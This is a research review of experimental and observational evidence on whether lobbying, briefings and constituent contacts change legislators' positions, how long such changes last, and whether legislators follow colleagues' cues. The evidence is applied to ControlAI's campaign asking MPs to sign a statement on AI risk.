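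Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of bills in the control group, 13.5% after a briefing from the advocate and 26.7% after one from the staffer. But by chance, the staffer was disproportionately assigned two bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjust for this, the staffer's effect drops from more than ten percentage points to 4.0 (standard error 3.1), and the advocate's is −1.2 (standard error 2.1).

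Camp and his co-authors conclude that the information was influential when it came from a staffer but not when it came from a lobbyist. The uncertainty in the estimates considerably weakens this contrast. The adjusted staffer estimate is compatible with effects from about −2 to 10 points, so it doesn't show on its own that the staffer had any effect. The gap between the two messengers is 5.2 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.7, so it could also be due to chance. The evidence that the staffer had an effect comes mostly from the 2015 experiment, where the estimate was similar and much more precise.

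The gap, if it is real, is between two individuals. The paper says the same staffer gave the 2015 briefings, so he was Zelizer, one of the paper's authors. Legislators may have trusted him because he worked for the caucus, as the paper suggests, or because he knew the research better or was more persuasive in meetings.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. The lobbyists there worked for colleges, and legislators counted as supportive if they tweeted in favour of a spending programme.

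| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Measure | Control | Lobbied | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, South | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| May 2016, North | College's own lobbyist, email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017, North | Same lobbyist, email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
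| March 2018, North | Trade association president, email | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

In the second and third experiments, the control group also received an email asking for a tweet, so the comparison measures the effect of the one-page report rather than the effect of being lobbied. In the fourth experiment, the control group was not contacted, but nobody in either group tweeted. Its standard error of zero is misleading because, with no tweets from 96 lobbied legislators, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

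The first experiment is the most relevant to ControlAI because the advocate met people in person. Its null result is fairly informative, since it makes an effect above about three points unlikely. The advocate reported meeting 22 of his 24 legislators, so missed appointments can't explain the null result.

Camp and colleagues offer several explanations. Legislators may discount information from anyone who wants something, or a message that attracts some of them may put others off. They also cite the "piranha problem", the statistical argument that many separate influences can't all have large, consistent effects on the same outcome. Party leaders, voters, donors, journalists and lobbyists all press legislators at once, so most attempts to influence them must fail most of the time. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the experiments tested only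 one or two contacts, whereas lobbyists tend to believe that their influence comes from long relationships. It concedes that there is hardly any experimental evidence on this.

### A test of persistence with nine tweets

The second and third experiments covered the same two programmes in consecutive years. 180 legislators took part in both, so their results can be used to check whether lobbying in 2016 still had an effect in 2017 and whether a second round added anything. The table gives the share of opportunities in 2017 that produced a supportive tweet. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

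| | Not lobbied in 2017 | Lobbied in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Not lobbied in 2016 | 2.4% (2 of 85) | 3.2% (3 of 95) |
| Lobbied in 2016 | 3.2% (3 of 95) | 1.2% (1 of 85) |

In the study, legislators lobbied in both years supported the programmes half as often as those never lobbied, but the difference was one tweet against two. The figures make a lasting effect of more than about six points unlikely, but are consistent with either a lasting effect of two or three points or none.

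These experiments also can't show whether conversions fade. The 2016 lobbying had no detectable effect to track over time. Zelizer's 2015 briefings did have an effect, but he measured it within a single short session.

### What voters want, and who calls

Some experiments have changed recorded votes, mainly by telling legislators about their own voters. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They sent district results to a randomly selected half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their districts' opinion.

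The legislators received information about their voters' opinions, not about the merits of the proposals. It worked because legislators often don't know what their voters think, particularly about a new proposal, and at least some want to know. Such information could therefore push a vote in either direction, and it would help a campaign only in districts where the public agreed with the campaign.

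Voters' opinions usually matter less than this experiment might suggest. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 recorded votes on 33 state laws with opinion in each legislator's district and found that votes matched district opinion 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Legislators' own ideology explained the votes better. Both findings can be true because a legislator can be willing to follow district opinion but rarely receive a reliable measure of it.

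Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that Michigan legislators assigned calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support it. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, an average of three emails had an effect of 20 points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. Yan (2020) compared calls from constituents with calls from an interest group's staff. According to Camp and colleagues, a call from the staff made legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents made them more likely to.

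ControlAI's experience with emails was much less encouraging. If its subscribers' 10,000 or so emails all went to their own MPs, the 650 MPs received an average of about 15 each. At most ten legislators (under 2%) signed as a result. This isn't an experiment, and emails to Westminster probably get less attention than calls to a state legislator with far fewer constituents. The requests also differed, since the Michigan callers asked for a vote on a particular bill that was coming up anyway, whereas an MP can leave an email about a statement unanswered.

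### Dinner in California

The largest effect in this literature came from changing where the meeting took place. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided the California legislature into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices, asked another to meet in a restaurant, and requested no meeting with the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a policy and say so on social media.

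Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* reports that legislators in the restaurant group expressed support over 25 points more often than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues give the effect as 12 points. The difference could arise if one figure covers everyone the firm invited and the other only those who came, but then only about half would have come, and the researchers describe acceptance as quite high. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

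For a campaign that holds most of its meetings in legislators' offices, the results from the office meetings matter more than those from the restaurant meetings. The office group was apparently no more supportive than legislators whom nobody had contacted. The restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose views were far from the interest group's, a pattern similar to that in Zelizer's briefings. Posting on social media after a pleasant dinner is also a very easy way to take a position, and the experiment didn't track whether legislators followed it with a vote.

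### Newer experiments, including one on AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran the only one of these experiments about AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and the control group's emails only described the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Engagement was 34% higher than in the control group for stories and 28% higher for expert information. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition.

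These are relative increases in attention, and clicking a link does not commit a legislator to anything. But the experiment suggests that legislators will look at AI material before they have a settled view. The researchers' later account, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that offices in states with no AI laws yet were significantly more likely to respond.

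*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), a more recent study, suggests that an early briefing may not change a later vote. Legislators' beliefs about the cost of policy proposals were inaccurate and biased at first, and became more accurate once they saw expert research. By the time of a vote, however, legislators seemed to have accurate beliefs anyway, because hearings, staff and debates had informed them. The effect of a briefing can therefore disappear without anyone changing their mind back, because the unbriefed legislators catch up. A campaign would then have gained a few months of earlier support, which may still be worth having if those months decide whether a bill gets a hearing.

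An experiment in Brazil may soon provide better evidence about legislation. The trial, registered as *Mobilizing Climate Change Legislation in Brazil* (Dal Bó, 2026), covers 2,500 municipalities and is due to end on 14 December 2026. In 2,000 of them, legislators see online messages, framed in one of two ways, about a climate bill that is ready to introduce. In half of those, a second campaign encourages citizens to contact their legislators. The researchers will count votes, bills introduced and bills approved. The trial assigns whole municipalities to each group, so a legislator who persuades colleagues in the same chamber won't distort the comparison.

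### Applying the results to AI briefings

If ControlAI's briefings caused all of the signatures behind the 48.5%, they had nearly ten times the effect of Zelizer's briefings and about twice the largest figure reported for a restaurant meeting in California. This is possible, since signing a statement is easier than cosponsoring a bill that costs money. It's more likely that many of the legislators were already willing to sign such a statement and the meeting gave them the opportunity.

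ControlAI's advisers also resemble the citizen advocate more than the caucus staffer, because they arrive with a request. If neutral messengers are more persuasive, which the evidence supports only weakly, a parliamentary researcher or a government scientist might do better with the same facts. Zelizer also had easier access than most outsiders, since he had the approval of the Speaker's office and nobody turned him down. Most outsiders have to compete for legislators' time, and Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, found that being a donor helps.

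The null results may understate what ControlAI can achieve, because the lobbyists in those experiments sought support for bills and budget items whose content was largely settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when someone is deciding what to propose and how to word it. ControlAI briefed legislators before there was any bill, and then drafted an amendment and a bill for Alex Sobel. Winning over one more legislator would barely change the average support an experiment measures, even if that legislator went on to introduce the bill.

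Early briefings do little to help legislators judge a specific bill. The legislators Zelizer studied learned about the particular bills they would be asked to support, including what each would cost. An MP who has heard only that superintelligence could cause extinction knows very little about whether ministers should be able to shut down a data centre, or for how long.

None of the experiments shows that a briefing can overcome a firm party line. Zelizer also expects support to spread much less between colleagues on contested issues. Legislators may have been open to persuasion on AI for only a short time. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support in both parties at first, helped by the lack of an established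 party position and by deference to academics. Agreement narrowed as lobbying became more coordinated and the debate moved from mild measures to stronger ones. British signatories of the statement faced a similar move to a stronger measure within months, with Sobel's bill.

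## How long changes of position last

Hardly anyone seems to have persuaded a group of legislators and then checked their views again months later. The nearest attempt, the two rounds of email lobbying on college funding, had no detectable effect in the first year, so it can't show how long an effect lasts. The rest of the evidence is indirect. Experiments on voters measure persistence well, but their subjects don't hold office. Congressional voting records follow legislators over decades, but those legislators weren't randomly assigned to briefings.

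### How quickly voters forget

The best-known experiment took place in Texas in January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists randomly choose when his television advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how many would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked opinion with telephone polls (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired, but the effect on the following week's opinion was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The main advertisement consisted of sweeping landscapes and pride in Texas, so it gave viewers hardly any argument to remember.

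*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how quickly the effect of campaign advertising fades by matching advertising in each market to surveys of voters. In the 2000 presidential race, half of the effect disappeared in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half disappeared in one or two days and no lasting effect was detectable. A small part of the presidential effect lasted at least six weeks. At a constant rate of decay, less than 1% would have remained after four weeks (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008), so some people must have changed their minds more durably.

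Hill and his co-authors explain this by distinguishing two ways people form opinions. Most people answer a pollster using whatever they happen to remember, so a message stops affecting their answers once they forget it. Others judge a message as they hear it and can remember that judgment after forgetting the reasons for it. Hill and his co-authors cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman in which the effects of strong arguments about urban growth had mostly worn off after 21 days, except among the few participants who most liked thinking hard.

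Written arguments have longer-lasting effects than advertisements. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an opinion piece moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. The experiment included an elite sample as well as a general one, which makes it more relevant to legislators than the Texas study, though a month is still a short time.

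Repeating a message seems to make its effect fade later, but doesn't prevent it from fading. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study of 2,588 people, compared participants who were sent one message about climate change with others who were sent three. After one week, durability was 83% with three messages and 32% with one. After eight weeks the gap had closed, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded.

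The main evidence that changes of position can last comes from *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), an experiment in which canvassers visited voters' homes in Miami. Some voters had a conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people, in which the canvasser asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The rest talked about recycling. The 501 voters who came to the door then received seemingly unrelated surveys. Those who had talked about transgender people were still less prejudiced than the recycling group three months later.

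A private briefing with questions is closer to that conversation than to a television advertisement, so a half-life of four days is probably much too pessimistic. A reasonable guess is that some of the effect could last three months in a legislator who took part actively, but nothing in the voter studies supports a guess of three years.

### Why legislators may differ

Once a campaign has published an MP's name as a signatory, the name stays on the list unless the MP asks for its removal, so the public position can easily outlast the belief behind it. An MP who has forgotten every argument in the briefing may still sign the next letter because refusing would look odd.

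Karol (2023), in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?*, summarises the usual view among political scientists that members of Congress stick to their positions because they fear looking "inconsistent and unprincipled". Staff can also help a position last by keeping the briefing paper and reminding the member about it when a debate comes up.

Legislators hear far more opposing messages than voters do. Hill and colleagues point out that a steady flow of messages can sustain an otherwise short-lived effect for years, and cite ideological conflict between parties as an example. A legislator's party sends such messages every week. If the party has no view on AI risk, the legislator may keep the new position by default. But if it later takes the opposite view, a legislator who had one meeting with a campaigner will have dozens with colleagues who disagree.

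### What the voting record of Congress measures

Members of Congress barely change their overall voting patterns. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009) write in *X-Politics* that members "die with their ideological boots on". Poole (2007) concludes in *Changing Minds? Not in Congress!* that members adopt a consistent ideological position once elected and keep it.

The method starts from how often two legislators disagree. If two senators vote on 500 roll calls and take opposite sides on 200, their disagreement score is 200 ÷ 500 = 0.40. A computer can turn the scores for every pair into a map, just as one could reconstruct a map of the United States from a table of driving distances between cities. Members who usually vote together are close together on the map. In recent Congresses, the map needs only one dimension, from liberal to conservative.

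Poole's own analysis used a related technique that assumes members never move, giving each one a single point on the map for an entire career. In Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores*, this technique correctly classifies 88% of about 15.7 million votes from the 1st Congress to the 113th. Predicting that everyone votes with the majority would get about two thirds right, so the fixed positions add a lot of accuracy.

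If individual members hardly change their positions, Congress as a whole can change only when voters replace them. McCarty and colleagues show that conservatives replaced the Senate's liberal and moderate Republicans of the late 1960s over the next forty years. A campaign would then do better to spend its money on elections than on briefings.

However, this is weak evidence about single issues. In the example above, if one senator switched sides on two AI votes, the disagreement score would rise from 0.400 to at most 0.404, too small a change to notice on the map. Poole's data also leave out roll calls with less than 2.5% of members in the minority, so a 99–1 vote on AI wouldn't count. The *X-Politics* maps allow a member to move only in a straight line over a career, so they can't show someone who moved and then moved back.

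A legislator can change his mind on a major issue while barely moving on the paper's map. Senator Robert Byrd, one of the paper's two examples of stability, moved only a short distance in nearly fifty years. Yet he filibustered the Civil Rights Act for more than fourteen hours in 1964 and later said he regretted it.

An analysis published by LSE (2017) compared legislators' votes on the same policies over time. It found that legislators were more often consistent, but sometimes contradicted their earlier positions when economic conditions in their districts changed. They did so more often on final passage than on procedural votes, which voters are less likely to notice. Party was still the best predictor of how they voted.

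### New issues: the case of gay rights

AI is a new issue on which most parties have no settled position, and there are reasons to expect legislators' positions to change more on such issues. *Thou Shalt Not Flip Flop*, by McTague and Pearson-Merkowitz, describes members as much freer to shape and reshape their positions before their party settles on one. Karol argued in a 2009 book that sitting politicians who adapt account for far more of the change in party positions than other scholars had thought. He also distinguished "groupless" issues, on which no organised part of a party's coalition has strong demands. A politician can adopt a position on such an issue without upsetting anyone, and can presumably drop it just as easily.

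Gay rights is the best-measured case. Karol's 2023 study divides the growth in Democratic support for anti-discrimination bills into change among members who stayed in Congress, differences between newcomers and the members they replaced, and changes in the size of the caucus. Between 1975 and 1992, the share of House Democrats cosponsoring the main bill rose by 30.8 percentage points. Members who changed their position contributed 22.6 points, or 73% of the increase. For a narrower bill between 1993 and 2004, they contributed 58%. In the Senate, the shares were 69% for the first bill and 57% for the second. Karol suggests that conversion mattered more for the first bill because the issue was still new.

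He also followed members who were in Congress both in 1993, when it wrote into law a ban on openly gay people serving in the military, and in 2010, when it repealed the ban.

| In Congress in both years | Opposed the ban in 1993 | Opposed the ban in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | 44 of 75 | 61 of 73 |
| House Republicans | 0 of 40 | 1 of 42 |
| Senate Democrats | 15 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Senate Republicans | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

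The House totals apparently differ between the years because two members changed party. Karol reports that all the Democrats who opposed the ban in 1993 still opposed it in 2010. Seven long-serving senators had changed sides by 2010. The motion to end debate needed 60 votes and passed 63 to 33, so it would have failed if four of the seven had kept their old position.

This is strong evidence that a change of position can last and can decide a law. But these weren't quick conversions. Joe Biden was a senator when the first gay rights bill appeared in 1974 and didn't cosponsor one until 2001. Gay rights groups also became more important in the Democratic coalition throughout the period, so Democrats who changed sides had growing support for keeping their new position. Barack Obama's position was less stable. He supported same-sex marriage in 1996, dropped that support when he sought higher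 office, and endorsed same-sex marriage again in 2012, after public opinion had moved.

### Republicans and greenhouse gases, 2007 to 2011

Several senior Republicans moved away from supporting climate legislation within about three years. In 2008 both presidential candidates promised a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The Republican candidate, Senator John McCain, had been introducing such bills with Senator Joe Lieberman since 2003. In 2010, facing a primary challenge from the right by J. D. Hayworth, McCain opposed a new cap-and-trade bill from Lieberman and Senator John Kerry.

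Senator Lindsey Graham helped Kerry and Lieberman write that bill but withdrew in April 2010 in a dispute over whether the Senate would take up immigration first. In June he said he would vote against it. Mark Kirk voted for a cap-and-trade bill in the House in June 2009, but by September he was running for the Senate and had promised to oppose it there. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, appeared in a 2008 television advertisement with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, calling for action on climate change. In 2011, as a presidential candidate, he called appearing in the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years.

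These politicians had gone further than signing a statement. They had sponsored climate bills, voted for them or gone on television, but they still changed position after their party turned against climate legislation. A Democratic president had taken up the issue, the country was in a deep recession, and the Tea Party movement was defeating Republicans it considered too moderate. Representative Bob Inglis, who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary in June 2010 by more than two to one. He had also voted for the bank bailout, so climate wasn't the only reason, but colleagues could reasonably take his defeat as a warning.

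House votes on climate bills give a rough measure of how long Republican support lasted. Eight Republicans voted for the cap-and-trade bill that passed the House in June 2009 by 219 to 212. Five of them were still in the House in April 2011, when it voted 255 to 172 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating greenhouse gases, with no Republican voting against the bill. Its sponsor, Fred Upton, had spoken of the need to reduce emissions two years earlier, before he sought the chair of the committee responsible for energy.

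The two votes were on different questions. A member could, without contradiction, want Congress to limit emissions and object to an agency doing it alone, and McCain could say that he disliked the details of the later bills. Still, the members who made these arguments didn't then pass a limit of their own.

People remember these cases because they are extreme. Taken with the gay rights votes, though, they suggest that whether members keep a new position depends more on which way their party is moving than on how firmly they first committed. Early Democratic supporters of gay rights kept their position for seventeen years as their party moved towards them, while Republican supporters of emissions limits mostly gave theirs up in two or three years as their party moved away.

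### Losing signatories at an election

A campaign can also lose supporters in an election without any of them changing their minds. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative politicians who sign up to broad environmental principles, had more than 130 MPs at its peak. When it reached 133, they made up half of the party's backbenchers, according to Cockburn in *Tory battle for net zero increasingly driving Conservative MPs to factionalism*. An evaluation by lgonza reports that 49 were left after the 2024 election. A table in the same evaluation gives the network 80 current members, possibly because that figure includes peers or later recruits.

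The fall from 133 to 49 mostly reflects the Conservatives' loss of seats rather than a loss of support for environmental policy. The party won 365 seats in 2019 and 121 in 2024, so the network's share of its MPs rose from about 36% (133 ÷ 365) to about 40% (49 ÷ 121). The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, made up of Conservative MPs who objected to the government's climate policies, lost a similar share of its members, 24 of 37, according to DeSmog's *Two Thirds of Anti-Net Zero Tories Wiped Out in UK Election* (2024). *New parliament considerably 'greener' than its predecessor, MP survey suggests* (2024) reports that support for the net zero target among Conservative MPs rose from 70% before the election to 81% after it.

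The 49 may also include newly elected MPs. The Spectator's *The Tory newbies who fear they could be the last* (2025) counts 26 first-timers among the 121. The remaining 95 had sat before and equal about 26% of the 365. If the network's members returned at that rate, about 35 of the 133 came back, and the other 14 of the 49 were new recruits.

The same percentage gives a worst case for a statement campaign. If the campaign had 50 MPs on its list and only 26% returned, it would have 13 left after the election. In 2019, when turnover was lower, roughly three quarters of MPs returned, which would leave about 38. ControlAI recruited just under three MPs a month, so it would need about a year to replace the losses in the first case and about four months in the second. The US House took seventeen years to reach the same 26%, with 115 of its 435 members from 1993 still there for the 2010 vote on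 military service.

ControlAI's list is less exposed to one party's defeat than the Conservative network's because it includes MPs from several parties, though 25 of its 44 MPs in May 2026 were Labour. If 26% of those Labour MPs returned at the next election, the same rate as for Conservatives in 2024, and 75% of the others did, the campaign would keep about 21 of the 44. About half of the campaign's Westminster signatories are peers, who don't face elections.

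When an MP loses a seat, the successor's position depends partly on whom the party chose as its candidate. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, opposes the net zero target and has promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, a pledge that Ward (2025) criticises in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In July 2026 she said she would block would-be MPs who back the target, according to Holder (2026) in *'How far their party has fallen'*. Her party's new "Candidates Covenant" requires candidates to commit to scrapping the target, according to *Kemi Badenoch is a climate denier* (Bright, 2026), a hostile commentary. If the party enforces this, the 81% support of 2024 could disappear at the next election even if no sitting MP changes position.

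Campaigners can prepare for turnover by approaching candidates before polling day, as Zero Hour, the campaign for a Climate and Nature Bill, did in 2024. *158 MPs back the CAN Bill* reports that more than 1,000 candidates declared support and that 158 of the bill's backers won seats, nearly a quarter of the Commons. It is even easier for a candidate to promise support than for an MP to sign up, since most candidates lose and never have to act on the promise.

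## Experiments on whether legislators follow their colleagues

A campaign can't meet every legislator, and elections remove some of those it has won over, so its prospects depend heavily on whether signatories bring in colleagues who never had the briefing. Political scientists use the term cue-taking for when legislators decide on a position by looking at what a trusted colleague, leader or expert has done.

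The idea that legislators follow their colleagues comes from interviews with members of Congress half a century ago. Donald Matthews and James Stimson argued in 1975 that members vote on more subjects than they can study, so they follow colleagues who know the subject and whose judgement they trust. Members told John Kingdon that they looked to someone else more than half the time before deciding how to vote. Zelizer, who ran the experiments on veterans' bills, says in his interview with Grossmann that Kingdon's figure could be too high, because a member may ask a friend's opinion only to check a decision already made.

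*Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) considers the alternatives to following a colleague's vote. Members can study a bill themselves, but they have little time. They can miss the vote, which may look bad at the next election. Or they can vote with most of their party, which doesn't help if the party is divided. A colleague on the relevant committee has read the bill and has some idea how voters and interest groups will react to it. That colleague's vote is most informative if the two members want similar things, so a pro-business conservative learns little about an energy bill from the vote of an environmentalist liberal.

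Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) argue that members rely on endorsements when colleagues, constituents or interest groups ask them to take a position on a bill outside their expertise, often before a committee has considered it and sometimes before anyone has introduced it. An MP whom campaigners ask to sign a statement on superintelligence is in much the same situation.

Voting records alone can't show that legislators take cues from their colleagues. Two conservatives from farming districts will usually vote the same way on a farm bill even if they never speak to each other, because they have similar opinions, similar voters and the same party leaders pressing them. In 1976 Richard Born looked for cue-taking in the records and found none. State delegations didn't become more or less united when one of their members joined or left a committee. Fong doubts that test, partly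 because most committee places change hands just after elections, when much else in Congress changes too. To isolate cue-taking, a researcher needs something that directly affects one legislator but not another, and then has to check whether the second legislator also changes position.

### Officemates in a Southern legislature

*Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (Zelizer, 2019) combines Zelizer's 2015 and 2016 experiments with briefings on veterans' bills to test whether legislators follow their colleagues. Most legislators in that state shared a suite with one or two others. They had private offices, but their assistants sat together in a common room, where Zelizer had a desk as an intern. The assistants talked all day, and he concluded that if a legislator shared a briefing with anyone, it would be with an officemate. Legislators could largely choose their officemates, who tended to be friends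 from the same party with similar or neighbouring districts.

In 2015, each legislator had a briefing on 4 of 16 bills, picked at random. Chance therefore also decided which bills the officemate heard about. In a suite of two, the 16 bills would on average divide like this:

| Who had a briefing on the bill | Bills out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Neither legislator | 9 |
| Only the legislator | 3 |
| Only the officemate | 3 |
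| Both | 1 |

The spillover is the difference between a legislator's support for the three bills on which only the officemate had a briefing and for the nine on which neither did. Their friendship can't explain a difference, because it is the same for all 16 bills.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Zelizer writes that for every ten legislators persuaded by a briefing, eight officemates followed, a spillover of 80% of the direct effect. In 2022 he told Grossmann it was about 60%. The direct effect was around five percentage points, so the spillover would be three or four. The 304 briefings in 2015 produced about 15 extra cosponsorships among the briefed legislators. If every legislator had exactly one officemate, the briefings would have produced another 9 to 12 among the officemates.

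Both ratios are rough because the 2015 direct effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.6 to 8.4 points. Even a spillover of exactly four points could be anywhere from about half the direct effect to more than twice it.

The timing suggests how officemates influenced each other. Sessions lasted about fourteen weeks, and Zelizer gave his briefings between weeks five and eight. Briefed legislators began to cosponsor more bills around week eight or nine, and the effect grew until week thirteen. Their officemates responded only around week ten, or even week twelve. Zelizer thinks legislators were watching what their colleagues did and copying it. If briefed legislators had been passing on the contents of the briefing, their officemates would probably have responded sooner. Some of the delay may be statistical, though, because a small effect takes longer to detect.

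If legislators mostly look to colleagues when a decision is near, a statement with no bill or deadline attached may spread slowly. The same signatures could have more influence once a vote is scheduled.

Zelizer also reports in his dissertation that legislators who had both a briefing and a cue were more supportive than the two separate effects would predict. A campaign might then do better to brief two close colleagues than two strangers. But there isn't much evidence to base a strategy on, because in suites of two, both legislators were briefed on only one bill in 16, or about 76 of the 1,216 combinations of legislator and bill in the 2015 experiment.

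All of these estimates assume that legislators influence each other only within suites. If a legislator heard about a bill from a friend down the corridor, Zelizer's method counts that legislator as unexposed, which raises support in the comparison group and makes the spillover look smaller than it was. The method also can't track a cue that an officemate passes on to someone else. Because few legislatures let members choose a friend as a suitemate, the spillover elsewhere could be weaker or could follow routes that are harder to observe.

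### A correction to the New Mexico result

A mistake about who influences whom can also lead researchers to report a spillover that the data don't support. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reexamined Butler and Nickerson's experiment, in which New Mexico legislators voted more in line with their districts after seeing local survey results. He wanted to know whether those legislators had also influenced colleagues who weren't given the results. If they had, the original estimate was too low.

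Coppock assumed that information passes between legislators with similar ideologies. He tried many combinations of direct and indirect effects to find the one most compatible with the actual votes. He concluded that the total effect was nearly twice what Butler and Nickerson had reported.

Three other political scientists then tried to replicate the analysis and found a coding error. In the table meant to record how close legislators were to one another, every pair was recorded as equally close. Coppock (2017) published corrected estimates, given here in percentage points. A negative number means the information made a legislator less likely to vote for the bill.

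| Effect | Original estimate (95% interval) | Corrected estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, on legislators who received the survey results | −30.0 (−57.5 to 0.0) | −25.0 (−62.5 to 17.5) |
| Indirect, through colleagues | −22.5 (−32.5 to −2.5) | −15.0 (−32.5 to 20.0) |

The corrected interval for the indirect effect runs from a large negative effect to a large positive one. Coppock withdrew his conclusion and said the experiment was too small to detect spillovers. The experiment doesn't show that legislators ignore one another either, since the best estimate is still 15 points. The 2014 article's abstract still gives the doubled effect, so anyone who cites it without the correction will overstate the evidence.

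Zelizer told Grossmann that he saw no effect from the briefings in the 2015 data until he found a mistake in his code.

### New committee members in Congress

Fong studied recorded votes in Congress, where nobody has been able to run an experiment like Zelizer's. When a member dies, resigns or changes committees mid-session, party leaders give the empty committee seat to a colleague. The newcomer soon learns more about the subject than most of the chamber by attending hearings and working on bills. Fong collected 289 of these appointments from 1979 to 2015 and checked whether the newcomer's usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's bills.

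He counted members as a newcomer's allies if they had cosponsored at least ten of the newcomer's bills over the previous three Congresses, or at least five if they belonged to the other party. For each newcomer and ally, he compared how often they agreed in the Congress before the appointment and in the Congress after it. He then subtracted the change in agreement between a similar pair of members from the same parties, neither of whom sat on the committee.

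Before the appointment, allies agreed with the newcomer on 73.5% of votes. Afterward, agreement rose 2.9 percentage points more than in the comparison pairs, or about four votes for each ally. The standard error is 1.0, so the true rise probably lies between 0.8 and 4.9 points.

Fong tests several other explanations for the effect. If allies were giving in to pressure from someone whose goodwill they need, the effect should be larger where the newcomer often cosponsors the ally's bills, and it wasn't. If the newcomer were the one who had changed, allies shouldn't have moved closer to longer-serving committee members who had voted like the newcomer all along, but they did. If the newcomer had steered the committee towards bills that the allies already liked, agreement should have fallen after the newcomer left the committee, and it didn't. Fong's explanation is that allies value the newcomer's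 knowledge, which a member keeps after leaving.

Allies from the other party seemed to respond more strongly (4.5 points) than allies from the newcomer's own party (1.4 points). Fong argues that a colleague's advice seldom changes anything within a party, because members already agree on 84% of votes and can follow the party line. Members of different parties agree on only 55%. The difference between the two effects may be chance, since it is about three points with a standard error of roughly two if the estimates are independent. There is stronger evidence that cues work across party lines than that they work better there than within a party.

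Fong estimates that all cues together decide 18.4% of a member's votes, with a 95% interval from 5.4% to 31.5%. A typical member has 45.6 sources of cues, each changing 3.9 of the roughly 945 votes in a Congress. This sum assumes that every cue changes a different vote, but two trusted colleagues on the same committee will often give the same advice on the same bill, and that vote is then counted twice. The estimate could also be too low, because all the members Fong studied were new to their committees, and established specialists may have more influence.

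Fong did this himself when he worked on Senator Mike Lee's staff. He told Grossmann that he read the finance bills and formed his own view, but also called Senator Pat Toomey's staff in case they had noticed something he had missed. Other offices called Lee's health care staff for the same reason.

Like Zelizer, Fong expects cues to matter less on issues that are prominent with voters. He also limits his conclusion to legislatures whose members "aren't totally under the thumb of the party". Government MPs at Westminster have less freedom than this in most votes, so cues there probably affect signatures, speeches and amendments more than votes. In Congress, the effect was about as strong after 1995 as before, despite polarization. But since 2010 fewer members have had allies in the other party, so cues have fewer ways to pass between parties.

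### Leaders' endorsements and public opinion

Party leaders also give cues to voters, whose reactions then reach legislators through elections. Climate change is a well-studied case.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared American conservatives' views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. How closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but it did not predict their views on evolution. A general distrust of science would not explain that difference. Tesler's explanation is that conservatives learned to doubt climate science from politicians and commentators.

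Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic leaders, not just following their own. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of what party leaders were saying in the news. Scepticism about climate science among Republicans was linked especially to messages from Democrats. Big Think reports that Democratic messages in favour of climate science preceded the scepticism, while changes in opinion didn't predict changes in the messages.

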